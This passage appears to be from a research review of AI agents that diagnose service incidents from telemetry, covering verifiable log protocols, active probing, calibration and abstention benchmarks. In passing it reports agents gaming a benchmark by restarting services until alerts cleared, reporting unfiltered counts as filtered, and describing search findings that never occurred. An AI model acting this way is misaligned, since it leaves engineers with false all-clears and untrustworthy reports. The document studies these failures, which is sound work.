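3. The collector checks the signature, the numbers and the link to the previous batch. It adds the batch to the store if all three are correct and otherwise rejects it.
4. At intervals, the collector writes a signed note of the latest batch to a separate place, out of reach of anyone who has access only to the store.
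5. When an agent queries a period, a program called the verifier checks the batches again, compares them with the separate note, and returns a status of complete, truncated, tampered or gap.

Suppose checkout has sent ten full batches, containing records 1 to 2,560. If the fourth batch is missing from the store, the numbers jump from 768 to 1,025 and the status is "gap". If somebody altered a record, its hash no longer matches and the status is "tampered". If the last two batches are missing, the numbers run to 2,048 without a gap, but the separate note gives 2,560, so the status is "truncated".

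The separate note can list only batches that the collector accepted. If checkout's machine is destroyed before it sends its last batch, that batch is missing from both the store and the note, so comparing them doesn't reveal the loss. The agent would need a heartbeat to discover that checkout had stopped sending data. The note also lags behind events. A range that runs past the latest note doesn't count as complete, so during an incident an agent may have to wait to learn whether the most recent records are complete.

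### What a complete range proves

He and Yu define a range as complete if every batch has a valid signature, the chain of hashes is unbroken, no number is missing, the verifier has the correct description of the record format, and the latest number agrees with the separate note. Their verified-negative theorem concerns exact searches, which test every record in the range. If an exact search of a complete range returns nothing, then the trusted recording code did not observe any matching event that the collector accepted.

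A complete range contains every record that the collector accepted from the services and period in question. The search tested all of them and would have returned any that matched. It returned none, so the collector accepted no matching records.

The theorem follows almost directly from the definitions. What the protocol adds is a program that can check the conditions. It supplies the declaration of completeness that a local closed-world rule needs, but only for accepted records. Whether a fault occurred in checkout is a separate question, as this breakdown of the detection probability shows:

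```
P(found | fault)  =  P(accepted | fault)  ×  P(found | accepted)
```

If the range is complete and the search is correct, the search finds every record the collector accepted, but some faults may not leave such a record. Suppose 70% of checkout's faults leave a record that the collector accepts, and the prior probability of a fault is 20%. An empty result from a complete range then lowers the probability to 7.0%. If the store had lost 30% of the accepted records, the same result would lower it only to 11.3%. For a freeze that never leaves a record, the probability stays at 20%, even though the range is still marked "complete".

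None of the five conditions requires the service named in the query to exist, so a search for a misspelled service can return nothing from a complete range without contradicting the theorem. The agent must also allow for inaccurate clocks. If the machines' clocks can be off by two seconds, a search from 10:00 to 10:10 could miss an event that happened just inside that period but has a timestamp just outside it.

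### Sixty questions about healthy services

He and Yu tested the protocol on two demonstration systems, a hotel booking site with 18 services and a shop with 14. They posed 60 queries asking whether a healthy service had suffered a fault while a neighbouring part of the system was failing. Agents using ordinary telemetry wrongly blamed the healthy service in 26.7% of cases, either by inventing errors or by mistaking lost records for a silent failure. Under the protocol, the range of records was certified complete and the service was correctly cleared in all 60. The researchers also cut network connections in 30 trials to make records go missing. The verifier flagged every loss, 28 as gaps and two as truncations. In a separate test, it detected all 500 deliberate changes to stored records.

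By the rule of three, 60 successes out of 60 are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 5%, and 30 out of 30 with a rate of up to 10%. A more important limitation than sample size is that the service was healthy in all 60 queries, so a program that always answered "no fault" would also have scored 60. The protocol eliminated the error of blaming a healthy service, but the test didn't cover the error of giving a false all-clear to a failing one. To test for that, the researchers would need services that failed without recording anything, where an agent might take the status "complete" to mean "healthy".

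The comparison also provides little evidence about how well models reason. The verifier is an ordinary program that compares numbers and hashes, and it would report the same status whichever model received it. In the 30 trials with lost records, the verifier raised a warning, but the trials don't show whether an agent would act on it. Dip and colleagues found that withholding a faulty result from models prevented far more wrong answers than warning them about it. A harness that withholds an empty result marked "gap" might therefore work better than one that passes on the result with its label.

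The main models in the evaluation, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, all date from 2024, and current models might blame healthy services less often. He and Yu were also testing their own design. They give a single error rate for three kinds of ordinary telemetry combined, and their protocol changes much more than the coverage record. For example, it shortens the records, and one version gives the agent a prepared map of the affected services. We therefore can't tell from the test how much of the improvement came from the completeness status, or whether a few heartbeats and drop counters would have done nearly as well.

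### When the missing record is the failure

In the examples so far, a missing record has mattered because it left an agent unsure what happened. Erman, Francini and Papadis argue in *Assurance-Scoped Reliability for Agentic Networks* (July 2026) that when agents run a network, a missing record can itself be a failure. In their main example, an agent receives a request to connect two sites with a guaranteed maximum delay. It plans a route, reserves capacity and sets up the equipment.

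Suppose the agent reserves capacity in a neighbouring operator's network and then changes its plan. If no record shows that it released the reservation, the operator can't tell whether the capacity is still tied up, even though customers may notice nothing. Or suppose the service that stores the company's policies goes down and the agent acts on a saved copy. Without a record that the copy was still valid, nobody can show that the agent had permission to act. Erman and colleagues call this an assurance gap, as distinct from an ordinary monitoring gap.

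A missing approval record raises two questions. The first is whether the agent had approval. If the store often loses records, a missing one is only weak evidence that it didn't. The second is whether the system can account for the action. It can't, even if the agent did everything right, and an engineer might reasonably suspend the agent for that reason without believing that it broke a rule.

To catch such gaps, Erman and colleagues start from a description of what the service may do and derive the records that each step must leave. In the network example, these records include the policy version, the plan, the age of the data behind the plan, and a key that prevents a repeated request from reserving the same capacity twice. A program then checks for each item. Models need this list of expected records because they are poor at noticing omissions on their own. To limit overhead, the design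 always keeps what recovery and accountability require and adds diagnostic detail only when the risk rises or evidence is missing.

The article presents a design and a method for validating it, but no test results. It also assumes that nobody fabricates evidence or breaks into the store. Signing batches could protect stored records from tampering, but a compromised agent could still sign a false record.

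### The cost of coverage, and code that records nothing

The extra data takes little space when batches are full. In the Agent Telemetry Protocol, the hashes and signature add 136 bytes to a batch of 256 records, and a 144-byte note follows every 1,024 records. Together they add about 0.67 bytes per record, while the records themselves average about 18 bytes. A service that writes one record a minute would need more than four hours to fill a batch, so it would have to send smaller ones. In a batch of one, the hashes and signature add 136 bytes to a single record.

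Adopting the protocol would probably take more effort than storing its data. Each service has to use the new recording library and define its records in a fixed format, and somebody has to protect the keys and run the collector and verifier. Simple coverage records take much less work, because the OpenTelemetry collector publishes its counters by default and Prometheus writes `up` for everything it scrapes. These are probably enough for an engineer who only wants to know whether checkout's records were arriving at 10:04. Signed chains are easier to justify where somebody might alter the log, or where the company may have to defend its conclusion to an auditor.

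None of these records can reveal an event that no code was written to notice. The protocol has a place to list known blind spots and excludes them from its guarantee, but nobody can list a blind spot they don't know about. *Telemetry that matters* (2026), from CNCF, the foundation that hosts Kubernetes and OpenTelemetry, describes a partial remedy. Automatic instrumentation collects telemetry without changes to a program's source code, which suits third-party software that a team can't edit. It could add a span for every call to an old payment program, but a span shows that the call took place and how long it took, not whether the amount was right. If checkout charges the wrong price and every call succeeds, the drop counters stay at zero, the heartbeats arrive on time and the verifier returns "complete".

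## Active probing

Active probing means taking a new measurement or creating a test event instead of relying on existing records. For example, a test payment can reveal that checkout charges the wrong price even when every record looks normal. Four kinds of probe can help an agent find out why its search for checkout errors between 10:00 and 10:10 returned nothing.

### Four ways to test a silence

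The easiest probe is a query that should return results even when there are no errors. Suppose an agent searches for errors from a checkout service and finds none. It can repeat the search with the same service name, time range and account, but ask for all log lines instead of only errors. A working checkout service constantly writes routine lines, so this query should return thousands. If it returns none, the name or time range is wrong, the account lacks access, or the service's lines stopped arriving. If it returns thousands, the error filter could still be wrong, so the agent can test it on a past day when the service certainly logged errors.

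Removing one filter and comparing the results can show which part of a query went wrong. Without the service filter, the error search might return 500 lines, including 60 from `checkout-svc`, which reveals the correct name. Li and colleagues recommend this retry as an easy way to tell a query that matched nothing from one that the service couldn't interpret. The agent has to read the service names in the rows, not just count the rows, because other services' errors would appear in either case.

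To catch filters that a service discards, Dip and colleagues check whether three counts add up:

```
errors from checkout-svc + errors from all other services = all errors
```

An agent can test whether a telemetry store applies a service-name filter by counting the records that match the name, the records that don't, and all records. If the store applies the filter, the first two counts should add up to the third, for example 60 + 440 = 500. If it ignores the service name, all three queries return 500, and the sum is wrong. The test doesn't catch a misspelled name, which matches 0 records and leaves 500 that don't match, so the counts still add up to 500.

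Dip and colleagues also tried changing a filter's value to see whether the count changed. This caught 26 of the 28 filter names that public research services ignored. In a later test, four wrong answers passed because the live total had changed slightly between the two queries. An agent should therefore compare counts for a period that has ended and whose late records have arrived.

The agent can test whether records get lost on the way to the store by sending a marked test event. For example, it could write an error line containing the code `probe-7f3a` and then search for it. If the line appears, the route from the point where it entered works now, but it may not have worked at 10:04. A line sent straight to the collector skips checkout's own queue, so it doesn't test that queue. Even if 20 out of 20 test lines arrive, the loss rate could be as high as 14%. If the system keeps only 1% of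 traces, the agent needs about 300 test requests for a 95% chance that at least one leaves a trace. Dip and colleagues list a similar check, in which a program writes a record and reads it back, but did not test it.

The fourth probe tests the service directly, for instance by placing an order with a test card. It can find faults that leave no record. If the payment fails, the agent can also check whether the failure produced an error line. If it didn't, the original empty search was weak evidence that checkout was healthy.

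| Probe | Explanation of the silence it tests | What a normal result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Query that must return something | Wrong query or refused access | Some records may be missing |
| Remove one filter and compare | Wrong or discarded filter | The fault may have left no record |
| Marked test event | Lost record | A real fault may not write a record |
| Test payment | No fault, or a fault that wrote no record | Other requests may fail, or may have failed earlier |

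An agent may have overlooked evidence within its reach, so it makes sense to read the existing records thoroughly before probing. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that agents diagnosing recorded incidents often failed to fetch the relevant evidence but rarely ignored it once they had it. Jha, Arora and colleagues then had a program follow the dependencies between components and choose which one the model examined next. Judged on the majority of three runs, GPT-5.1's F1 score for naming the faulty component rose from 8.6% to 86.1%, and Gemini 3 Flash's rose from 74.3% to 92.1%. Both models improved without taking any new measurements.

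### What a probe is worth

Suppose a weak log search has left a 14.9% chance that checkout has a fault. The agent can escalate the case to an engineer or close it, with these losses:

| | Checkout has a fault | Checkout is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | 0 | 10 |
| Close the case | 100 | 0 |

The expected loss is 0.149 × 100 = 14.9 for closing the case and 0.851 × 10 ≈ 8.5 for escalating it. Without more evidence, the agent should escalate.

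Now suppose that a test payment costs 1, catches 95% of faults and never gives a false alarm. If the payment fails, the agent escalates and loses nothing more. If it succeeds, the chance of a fault drops to 0.9%, and the agent closes the case. The expected total is

```
0.149 × 0.05 × 100  +  1  ≈  1.7
```

The first term is the loss from faults that the test misses. The probe therefore saves about 6.8 per investigation.

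A probe is useful only if its result could change the agent's decision. With these losses, escalating is better whenever the chance of a fault is above 1 in 11, or 9.1%. If a probe that catches only 30% of faults finds nothing, the chance of a fault falls from 14.9% to 10.9%, so the agent would escalate anyway. A probe has to catch about 43% of faults before it can change the decision, and about 50% before it prevents more expected loss than running it adds.

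The 95% test may also be a waste if the agent is already fairly sure:

| Chance of a fault | Best choice without the probe | Expected loss without it | Expected loss with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | Close | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 2.4% | Close | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| 14.9% | Escalate | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| 50% | Escalate | 5.0 | 3.5 |
| 80% | Escalate | 2.0 | 3.0 |

The test is worth running when the chance of a fault is between about 1.1% and 60%. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) derives a related rule for an agent whose plan has been disrupted. Diagnosing the disruption has value only if the agent thinks the answer could fall on either side of the threshold for changing the plan. The value depends on where the probability lies relative to that threshold, not on total uncertainty. In the table, the agent is most uncertain at 50%, but the test saves only 1.5 there, compared with 6.8 at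 14.9%.

Many researchers instead rank probes by expected information gain, which is the average reduction in uncertainty:

```
gain = H(before) − sum over results of P(result) × H(after that result)
```

H is entropy, which is 1 bit for an even chance between two possibilities and 0 for certainty. The test payment gains more information at 50% (0.86 bits) than at 14.9% (0.55 bits), but its savings are larger at 14.9%. Information gain is a reasonable guide to finding a cause when all mistakes are equally harmful, but a poor guide to whether a probe is worth running when a missed fault does ten times as much harm as a needless escalation.

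Probing also takes time. *Ask the World Before Acting* (2026) analyses how probing improves an agent's beliefs but takes up steps that the agent could have used for its task. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, treat delay as a discount, with each check multiplying the reward for a correct answer by a factor γ. With two suspects, one check identifies the culprit, so an agent should answer at once if its leading suspect's probability is above γ, and check first if it is below.

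Ding and colleagues give the same rule for any number of suspects, but it can fail with three. Suppose the probabilities are 40%, 30% and 30%, and γ is 0.5. The rule recommends a check, but the expected reward is 0.4 for answering at once and at most 0.35 for checking first. If a check clears only one of several suspects, the agent still has to check again or guess among the rest.

### How well agents choose tests

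Little direct evidence exists on active probing in telemetry. Many benchmarks replay recorded incidents, so an agent can search the data but can't send a test payment. Wang, Yu and colleagues used saved responses in *Cloud-OpsBench* partly because live systems vary from run to run and cost more to operate. *Auditable Graph-Guided Root Cause Analysis for Kubernetes Incidents* (2026) reports trials on a live cluster, but the alerts and traces were too unstable for controlled scoring.

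*A Network Arena for Benchmarking AI Agents on Network Troubleshooting* (Wang, Cornacchia et al., 2025) gave agents more than 30 tools for diagnosing faults in emulated networks. Some tools read existing counters, and others sent new traffic, such as a ping or a web page request. GPT-5 named the root cause in 55.3% of runs on 150 incidents, compared with 22% for GPT-5-mini. In its successful runs, GPT-5 made broader use of tests that exercised an application, while GPT-5-mini relied mostly on checks of network settings.

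This fits the idea that direct tests help, but GPT-5 is also the stronger model. GPT-5-mini used application tests more often in its failed runs than in its successful ones. The study had no group of agents limited to passive tools, so it can't show how much the active tools contributed.

Dip and colleagues made a cleaner comparison, using a catalogue of records instead of telemetry. A judge model assessed whether each count was trustworthy, and the harness withheld the counts that the judge flagged. When the judge saw only the agent's own results, agents gave wrong answers in 70.8% of runs with a silent fault. When it also saw the results of extra queries that checked the filters, the rate fell to 6.1%. However, the extra queries mostly exposed wrong counts without supplying the right ones. Agents gave the correct count in only 3.5% of these runs and no count in 90.4%.

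In *HESP*, Liu and Wang (2026) studied how agents choose probes when investigating simulated security alerts. Each alert had one of eight causes, including attacks, misconfigurations and false alarms. The agent could choose from ten read-only probes, each of which used 1 to 3 units of a 10-unit budget. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, reached a correct verdict with valid evidence in at most 12.5% of cases when it chose its own probes. Choosing probes at random instead raised its success rate by about 56 percentage points. When a program tracked the probability of each cause and ran the probe with the most expected information per unit of budget, the model succeeded in every case.

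Normal results can narrow a search. In one alert, a spike in failed logins had nine possible explanations, including "other", each with a probability of about 11%. The program first checked where the requests came from and found nothing unusual, which left four plausible explanations at about 24% each. It then checked the access pattern, which was also normal, leaving three at about 33% each. On its third probe, it found an administration page open to the public, which raised the probability of that explanation to about 97%. The model, Llama-3.1-8B, had proposed reading the login log all three times.

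The same model requested another probe instead of stopping in all 3,389 of its decisions, even when one cause had a probability above 99.9%. A rule that ended the investigation once the evidence was strong enough raised the model's success rate from 0 to 91.7%.

The program needed to know how often each probe returned each result under each cause. Liu and Wang counted these frequencies in earlier runs with known causes. When they used the models' own estimates instead, success rates were between 6.9% and 37.5%. These were small models in an artificial setting, but an engineering team would also have to estimate detection probabilities.

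A much stronger model also had trouble predicting what a fault would look like. *RoboDx* (Dan, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 a list of possible causes for a simulated robot's fault and let it request measurements, but hid the robot's software. Opus named the cause in 42 of 94 tasks. In 46 of its 52 wrong answers, the measurements it had requested were enough to identify the cause. Giving Opus every available measurement raised its success rate only from 45% to 54%. When it could use a simulator to see what each possible cause would produce, it identified the cause every time. Some of the errors may instead have occurred because 50 of the tasks had two faults and the prompt did not mention that possibility.

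In one task, Dan had removed a cap on the robot's speed command. Opus measured the robot's top speed on a long straight, found it was at the permitted limit, and ruled out a missing cap. But a later line of code also limited the speed, so the measurement would have been the same with or without the fault. A test that only loads the shop's payment page has the same flaw if the fault is in the code that charges cards.

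In chemistry, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro chose experiments better than two standard automated methods did. The model still identified reaction mechanisms less accurately than a method that could simulate the results.

Ding and colleagues found that agents also judge poorly whether a test is worth the time and resources it takes. Even agents trained on the tasks did not learn the best policy, but models did better when the prompt included the relevant probabilities. A model's own confidence may be a poor source for these probabilities. On one set of factual questions, stated confidence differed from accuracy by about 62 percentage points on average, and by about 3 after the researchers corrected it using past results. An engineer could likewise give an agent measured failure rates and the time and resources each test takes, so that it doesn't have to guess them.

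### Probes that mislead

A test payment can succeed despite a fault if it takes a healthy path. If one of checkout's twelve copies is broken and requests are spread evenly, a single test has a 1 in 12 chance of reaching the broken copy. Its chance of detecting the fault is therefore at most about 8%, far below the 43% at which a success could change the agent's decision in the earlier example. The agent should make the test as similar as possible to the failed payments, for instance by using the same card type and region.

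Intermittent faults are also easy to miss. If 5% of payments fail at random, there is a 60% chance that ten test payments all succeed. The agent needs about 60 test payments for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

The fault may also be over before the test begins. In *SRE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark on a live system, faults last four to twelve minutes before the software reverses them. A test payment at 10:20 cannot detect a fault that ended at 10:08. If half of the suspected faults ended before the agent could test for them, the 95% test would catch only 47.5% of faults, and the expected loss with the probe would be 8.8, slightly worse than escalating at once.

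Retrying a call can get past a brief fault but not a lasting one. Dip and colleagues tested a harness that sent every call twice and used the second response. When faults affected only the first call, agents using this harness completed 60.4% of tasks, compared with 47.6% under the researchers' own system. When faults lasted, agents still gave wrong answers in 74.4% of runs, about the same as without the retry. The harness also repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average. Changing the query can also fail. Li and colleagues saw agents guess one wrong department name after another.

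Removing a filter can also lead an agent to misreport what it counted. For example, it might drop the service name from its error search, get 500 lines from the whole shop, and report that checkout had 500 errors. Li and colleagues warn against this after seeing a model report an unfiltered result as if it were filtered. Dip and colleagues guard against it with a harness that accepts a count only from a query that passed its checks and had at least as many conditions as any other query in the run.

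Probes can also make an incident worse. If checkout normally handles 212 requests a minute, 60 test payments in one minute add 28% to its load. Each may reserve stock or send a confirmation email. Each also adds records that another agent could mistake for customer activity, so test payments need a tag so that other searches can exclude them. Even a read-only query can further slow an overloaded data store.

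Restarting a service to see whether the problem goes away is a particularly poor test. It can destroy log lines still in memory, and a cleared alert doesn't prove that the fault is gone. According to *SREGym* (2026), an agent could pass 8 of 18 repair problems in the ITBench benchmark by repeatedly restarting services until the alert cleared, without fixing the defect. *SREGym* therefore checks the state of the live system instead of its alerts.

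### Permissions and read-only defaults

Testing a query requires only read permission. Sending a marked event requires permission to write to the telemetry system, and making a test payment requires permission to act on the live service. Many diagnostic agents have only read permission. *ARGUS* (2026), a Kubernetes diagnosis assistant developed with an industrial partner, uses four read-only servers for cluster state, metrics, logs and messaging. Jha and colleagues also avoid interventions, because acting on a wrong diagnosis is risky.

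Read-only access also limits the damage if somebody manipulates the agent. Liu and Wang point out that an attacker may control some of the evidence, such as the text of a web request that ends up in a log. Their controller runs only probes from a fixed read-only list, whatever the model proposes. An attacker might still mislead the agent about the cause of an alert, but couldn't use the agent's probes to change the system.

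A read-only agent can't find out for itself whether checkout is failing and leaving no record. It has to ask someone to run a test, or the team has to give it a narrow permission in advance. For example, the team could set up a payment of a fixed amount, marked as a test, and limit how often the agent may run it. Wang, Cornacchia and colleagues built a platform that enforces limits of this kind by specifying which machines and tools each agent may use.

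*From Guessing to Seeing* (2026) applies a similar restriction to program repair. Its agent may add logging around suspicious code but may not change the program's logic, and the system undoes the addition if the program no longer compiles. The added logging could help with a fault that leaves no record, but only the next time the fault occurs.

An agent can be allowed to test a service without being allowed to repair it. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) proposes that an agent investigate stalled data transfers and recommend a specific change for the responsible operator to authorise. After authorisation, an independent test checks whether transfers have recovered. The proposal has no measured results, but it avoids relying on the agent's own diagnosis as proof that the repair worked.

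## Hedging and abstention when the record cannot decide

An agent may read every record it can reach, lack permission to run a test, and still have several explanations that fit the evidence. It then has to say so in a way that helps the engineer decide what to do.

### Faults that leave identical records

Suppose the gateway logs 30 requests to checkout that timed out, and checkout's log has no record of them. The part of checkout that accepts requests may have frozen, or a faulty network link may have dropped the requests. Both faults would leave exactly these records, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1 and the records don't favour either.

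A cause is identifiable from a set of records if no other possible cause would have produced the same records. Otherwise, no reasoning over those records can single it out. Suppose only a link fault or a freeze could have produced the records, and link faults are three times as common. An agent that always blames the link is then right 75% of the time, and no agent limited to these records can do better. In *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, a survey of agents that run software services, Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026) conclude that such an agent must either request another measurement or report that its evidence doesn't separate the remaining explanations.

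The same records can be enough to answer some questions but not others. Here they show that requests failed, and they make the payment service an unlikely cause, because the requests apparently never reached it. An agent that reports "a freeze in checkout or a fault in the link to it" narrows the engineer's search from 29 places to two.

A cause can also leave evidence that isn't enough to identify it. In Gopal and Krishnan's audit, the component labelled as the cause had unusual metric readings in 69 of 70 cases, but other components can have unusual readings too.

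### Calibration and the Brier score

Abstention means declining to give a definite answer. Hedging means giving an answer with a degree of confidence. An agent's hedges are calibrated if the claims it makes with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, the claims it makes with 60% confidence are right about 60% of the time, and so on:

```
P(claim is correct | stated confidence = p)  =  p
```

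The Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts, grades stated probabilities against what happened. It is the average of

```
(stated probability − outcome)²
```

where the outcome is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false. Lower is better. Suppose an agent reports ten times that checkout is healthy and is right nine times. If it stated 90% confidence each time, its score is (9 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.09. If it stated 100%, its score is 0.10, and if it stated 50%, its score is 0.25.

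Calibration alone isn't enough. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that a forecaster who always gives the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, yet this tells nobody which answers to trust. The Brier score does penalize such a forecaster. Take 1,000 situations in which checkout has failed 200 times, and a log search that detects 30% of the failures:

| Stated chance of a fault | Calibrated? | Brier score |
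|---|---|---|
| Always 20% | Yes | 0.160 |
| 100% after an error line, 0% after silence | No | 0.140 |
| 100% after an error line, 14.9% after silence | Yes | 0.119 |

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) also notes that good overall calibration can hide poor calibration on some kinds of cases. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence in every conclusion. Half of its conclusions rest on error lines and are always right, and half rest on empty searches and are right 80% of the time. The agent is right 90% of the time overall, so it looks calibrated, but its conclusions from empty searches are wrong twice as often as its stated confidence implies. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) found that, on maths, factual and common-sense questions, a model with the best overall calibration could fail when the researchers checked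 each category separately. A team that relies on an agent's all-clears should therefore score its conclusions from empty searches separately.

An agent with calibrated probabilities can use a rule to decide when to abstain. It declines to declare the checkout service healthy whenever a fault is likely enough that escalating would do less harm. An agent without calibrated probabilities has to judge directly whether the evidence is sufficient, and researchers have mostly tested that judgement.

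### Traces that show a failure but not its origin

*TelemetrySuffBench* (Zhu and Pu, August 2026) is built from artificial traces of agents at work. In each trace, a chain of components has to update one ticket, document or order. The trace lists a valid reference to the right record and another to a wrong record. To create a fault, the researchers made one component pass on the reference to the wrong record.

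The fault is delayed, because nothing looks wrong at the step where the wrong reference enters. Several steps later, another component looks up the reference and gets the wrong record. A tool then updates that record without an error, and a final check finds the mismatch. The model has to name the step where the reference entered.

The main set has 96 clean traces and 108 pairs of faulty ones. The two traces in a pair have the same task, symptoms and ending, but the wrong reference enters at a different component. Zhu and Pu gave five models several versions of each trace:

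| Version of the trace | Failure detection (F1) | Exact origin step |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| Metadata, OpenTelemetry fields or OpenInference fields | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| Only step types, statuses and links | 82.7–100% | 0% |

OpenInference is a set of conventions for tracing AI applications. In the three versions in the middle row, the models could see that the final check had failed, which is enough to detect a fault. But 98% to 99% of their answers named the update to the wrong record, which was only a symptom. These scores don't measure OpenTelemetry as a whole, because Zhu and Pu used only a conservative set of general fields.

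To find out which information mattered, the researchers removed one kind at a time. Hiding the reference that each component had chosen reduced every model's accuracy at naming the origin step to zero. Without that reference, the two traces in a pair are identical, so a model that gives both the same answer can score at most 50%. The models scored zero because 98.1% of their answers named the step that looked up the reference, where the trouble first became visible.

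Four of the five models were at least as accurate when the tools' inputs and the changes the tools made were hidden. A team that wants to trace faults in its agents should probably record what each component chose and where the choice came from before adding more detail about results.

Real failures are harder to trace. On 218 public traces of failures in other agent systems, the same models identified the decisive step in 9.6% to 24.3% of cases when they had the full content, and in none when Zhu and Pu hid that content.

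### Naming a cause without evidence for it

Zhu and Pu then tested whether models abstain when they should. For 72 pairs of traces, they hid enough information to make the model's input character-for-character identical for both traces. Two different origins fit that input, so the right answer is that the evidence is insufficient. An answer that names one origin counts as unsupported even if it happens to be right.

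Each ambiguous pair came in two forms. The sparse form kept as few kinds of information as possible, and the rich form kept as many as possible while the two traces stayed identical. Other versions of the same pairs had enough information to identify the origin. Two rates measure the two opposite errors:

```
unsupported answers   =  ambiguous traces where the model named one origin
                         / all ambiguous traces

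needless abstentions  =  answerable traces where the model abstained
                         / all answerable traces
```

The standard prompt included a rule to abstain if the evidence didn't support a single origin. On the sparse traces, no model gave a valid answer that named a single origin. On the rich traces, results ranged from good to the worst possible. The table covers only the rich traces and also includes results for a prompt with an instruction to eliminate rival origins before answering.

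| Model | Unsupported, standard prompt | Unsupported, elimination prompt | Needless abstention, standard prompt | Needless abstention, elimination prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.4% | 13.9% | 24.3% | 34.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87.5% | 38.9% | 3.5% | 7.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Elimination helped three models but led to some needless abstentions. Zhu and Pu also measured how often each model either named the right origin or rightly abstained, across sparse and rich traces. This share rose from 74.1% to 86.1% for GPT-5.5, but by only one point, to 75.7%, for GPT-5.6 Sol. It fell from about 38% to 26% for DeepSeek and Qwen, so the instruction led them to give fewer correct answers elsewhere in the test without fixing the error. On a fresh set of traces, elimination reduced DeepSeek's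 unsupported answers, so the 100% in the table may not hold for that model on other traces.

Models abstained on sparse traces but often answered on rich ones, although the two are equally undecidable. This suggests that models respond to how full a record looks. Results from earlier versions of the traces also fit this reading. When the traces showed only step types, statuses and links, 47.7% of answers were abstentions. When tool names and arguments were added, nearly all answers named a symptom, even though the added fields were almost useless for finding the origin.

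However, the rich traces also contain an anomaly that a model can name as the cause. Under the elimination prompt, most of the remaining unsupported answers named the lookup, the wrong update or the failed check. The models may therefore be responding to the anomaly rather than to the amount of data. Researchers could test this by padding the sparse traces with irrelevant detail and seeing whether the models start naming causes.

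Models don't always show restraint when records are sparse, either. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), which asks models for root causes based on incident reports, attributes most of their errors to hallucination and faulty reasoning where the context was thin. In one case, a model blamed a file-upload failure on a generic "backend service, API, or database" problem when the cause was a load balancer configuration change. Zhu and Pu gave models the option to abstain in every prompt, which may explain some of the restraint they saw.

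The abstention results also come from a single artificial family of faults, in which a wrong reference takes effect later. Zhu and Pu tried a second kind of fault on one model and again found that the model couldn't locate the origin once they hid the faulty decision, but they didn't test abstention there. The answerable and ambiguous rich traces also differ in ways other than whether they have an answer, so a model could use other cues to tell them apart. The format gives no credit for narrowing the cause to two components, although that would be the most useful correct answer.

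### A search tool that can refuse

A tool can also return a message that the evidence is missing. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, October 2026) tested how agents respond to such a message. An ordinary document search returns its closest matches even when nothing in the collection answers the question. The researchers ran 557 questions with answers in a collection of 21 million Wikipedia passages, once with the whole collection and once with the answer removed. In the second case, they replaced the search results with a refusal.

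Agents based on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly accepted it. These are their average results on the questions without an answer in the collection:

| What the agent received | Abstained |
|---|---|
| Ordinary search results | 24.4% |
| Ordinary results, and a system prompt to answer "unknown" without evidence | 32.3% |
| Ordinary results with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
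| A message that the search found nothing reliable | 83.7% |
| The same message, with a suggestion to search again or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

With the plain message, wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. The warning hardly helped, because the agents still relied on the passages they were shown. This supports the idea that visible material prompts an answer, even when it is irrelevant, as these passages were by design. After an ordinary search, agents copied 65% of their wrong answers from a passage the search had returned.

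Three other agents usually didn't abstain. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 abstained in 3.2% of cases after a refusal, and in 17.3% when the instruction was in the system prompt instead. They answered from memory, and were right without any supporting passage in 39% of cases. Search-R1, a smaller model trained to search, abstained in under 1% of cases. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its reasoning described findings that no search had returned.

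The success of empty lists at getting agents to abstain doesn't carry over to telemetry. When an agent searches for an author's name, an empty list gives it no name to report, so abstaining is natural, but when it searches for checkout errors, an empty list looks like the answer "none". Li and colleagues saw agents respond to empty lists by falsely stating that no such people existed. A telemetry store therefore needs to return an explicit message when it can't answer. Agents should be less tempted to answer from memory in telemetry, since their training data doesn't include this morning's checkout errors.

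The refusals in these tests were unrealistically accurate because the researchers knew which questions had no answer. When a simple program had to guess from the search scores, it refused at least once for only 16% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 37% in the other, and Qwen3-8B's abstention rate reached only 25.7%. A language model acting as judge caught more of the unanswerable questions, but it also refused over a quarter of the answerable ones. Sequence numbers or a drop counter in a telemetry store make the task easier, because they reveal many gaps without any guessing.

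A tool can help keep an agent from blaming a cause for a problem that doesn't exist by reporting a well-founded negative. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of its own product, describes a coding agent that had to explain an incident that never happened. The agent found refused connections in checkout's logs and blamed a restart from 74 minutes earlier. When the vendor's tool returned "no active root cause", the agent had grounds to conclude that nothing was wrong. The vendor has an interest in this finding, and the tool's message is only as reliable as the monitoring behind it.

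### Abstention research since 2025

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, June 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including over 35,000 that had no proper answer. Some lacked a necessary detail, and others rested on a false premise. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Training models to reason at length reduced abstention by 24% on average, and these models often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models represent internally that a problem has no solution but fail to abstain. A system prompt listing situations that call for abstention helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

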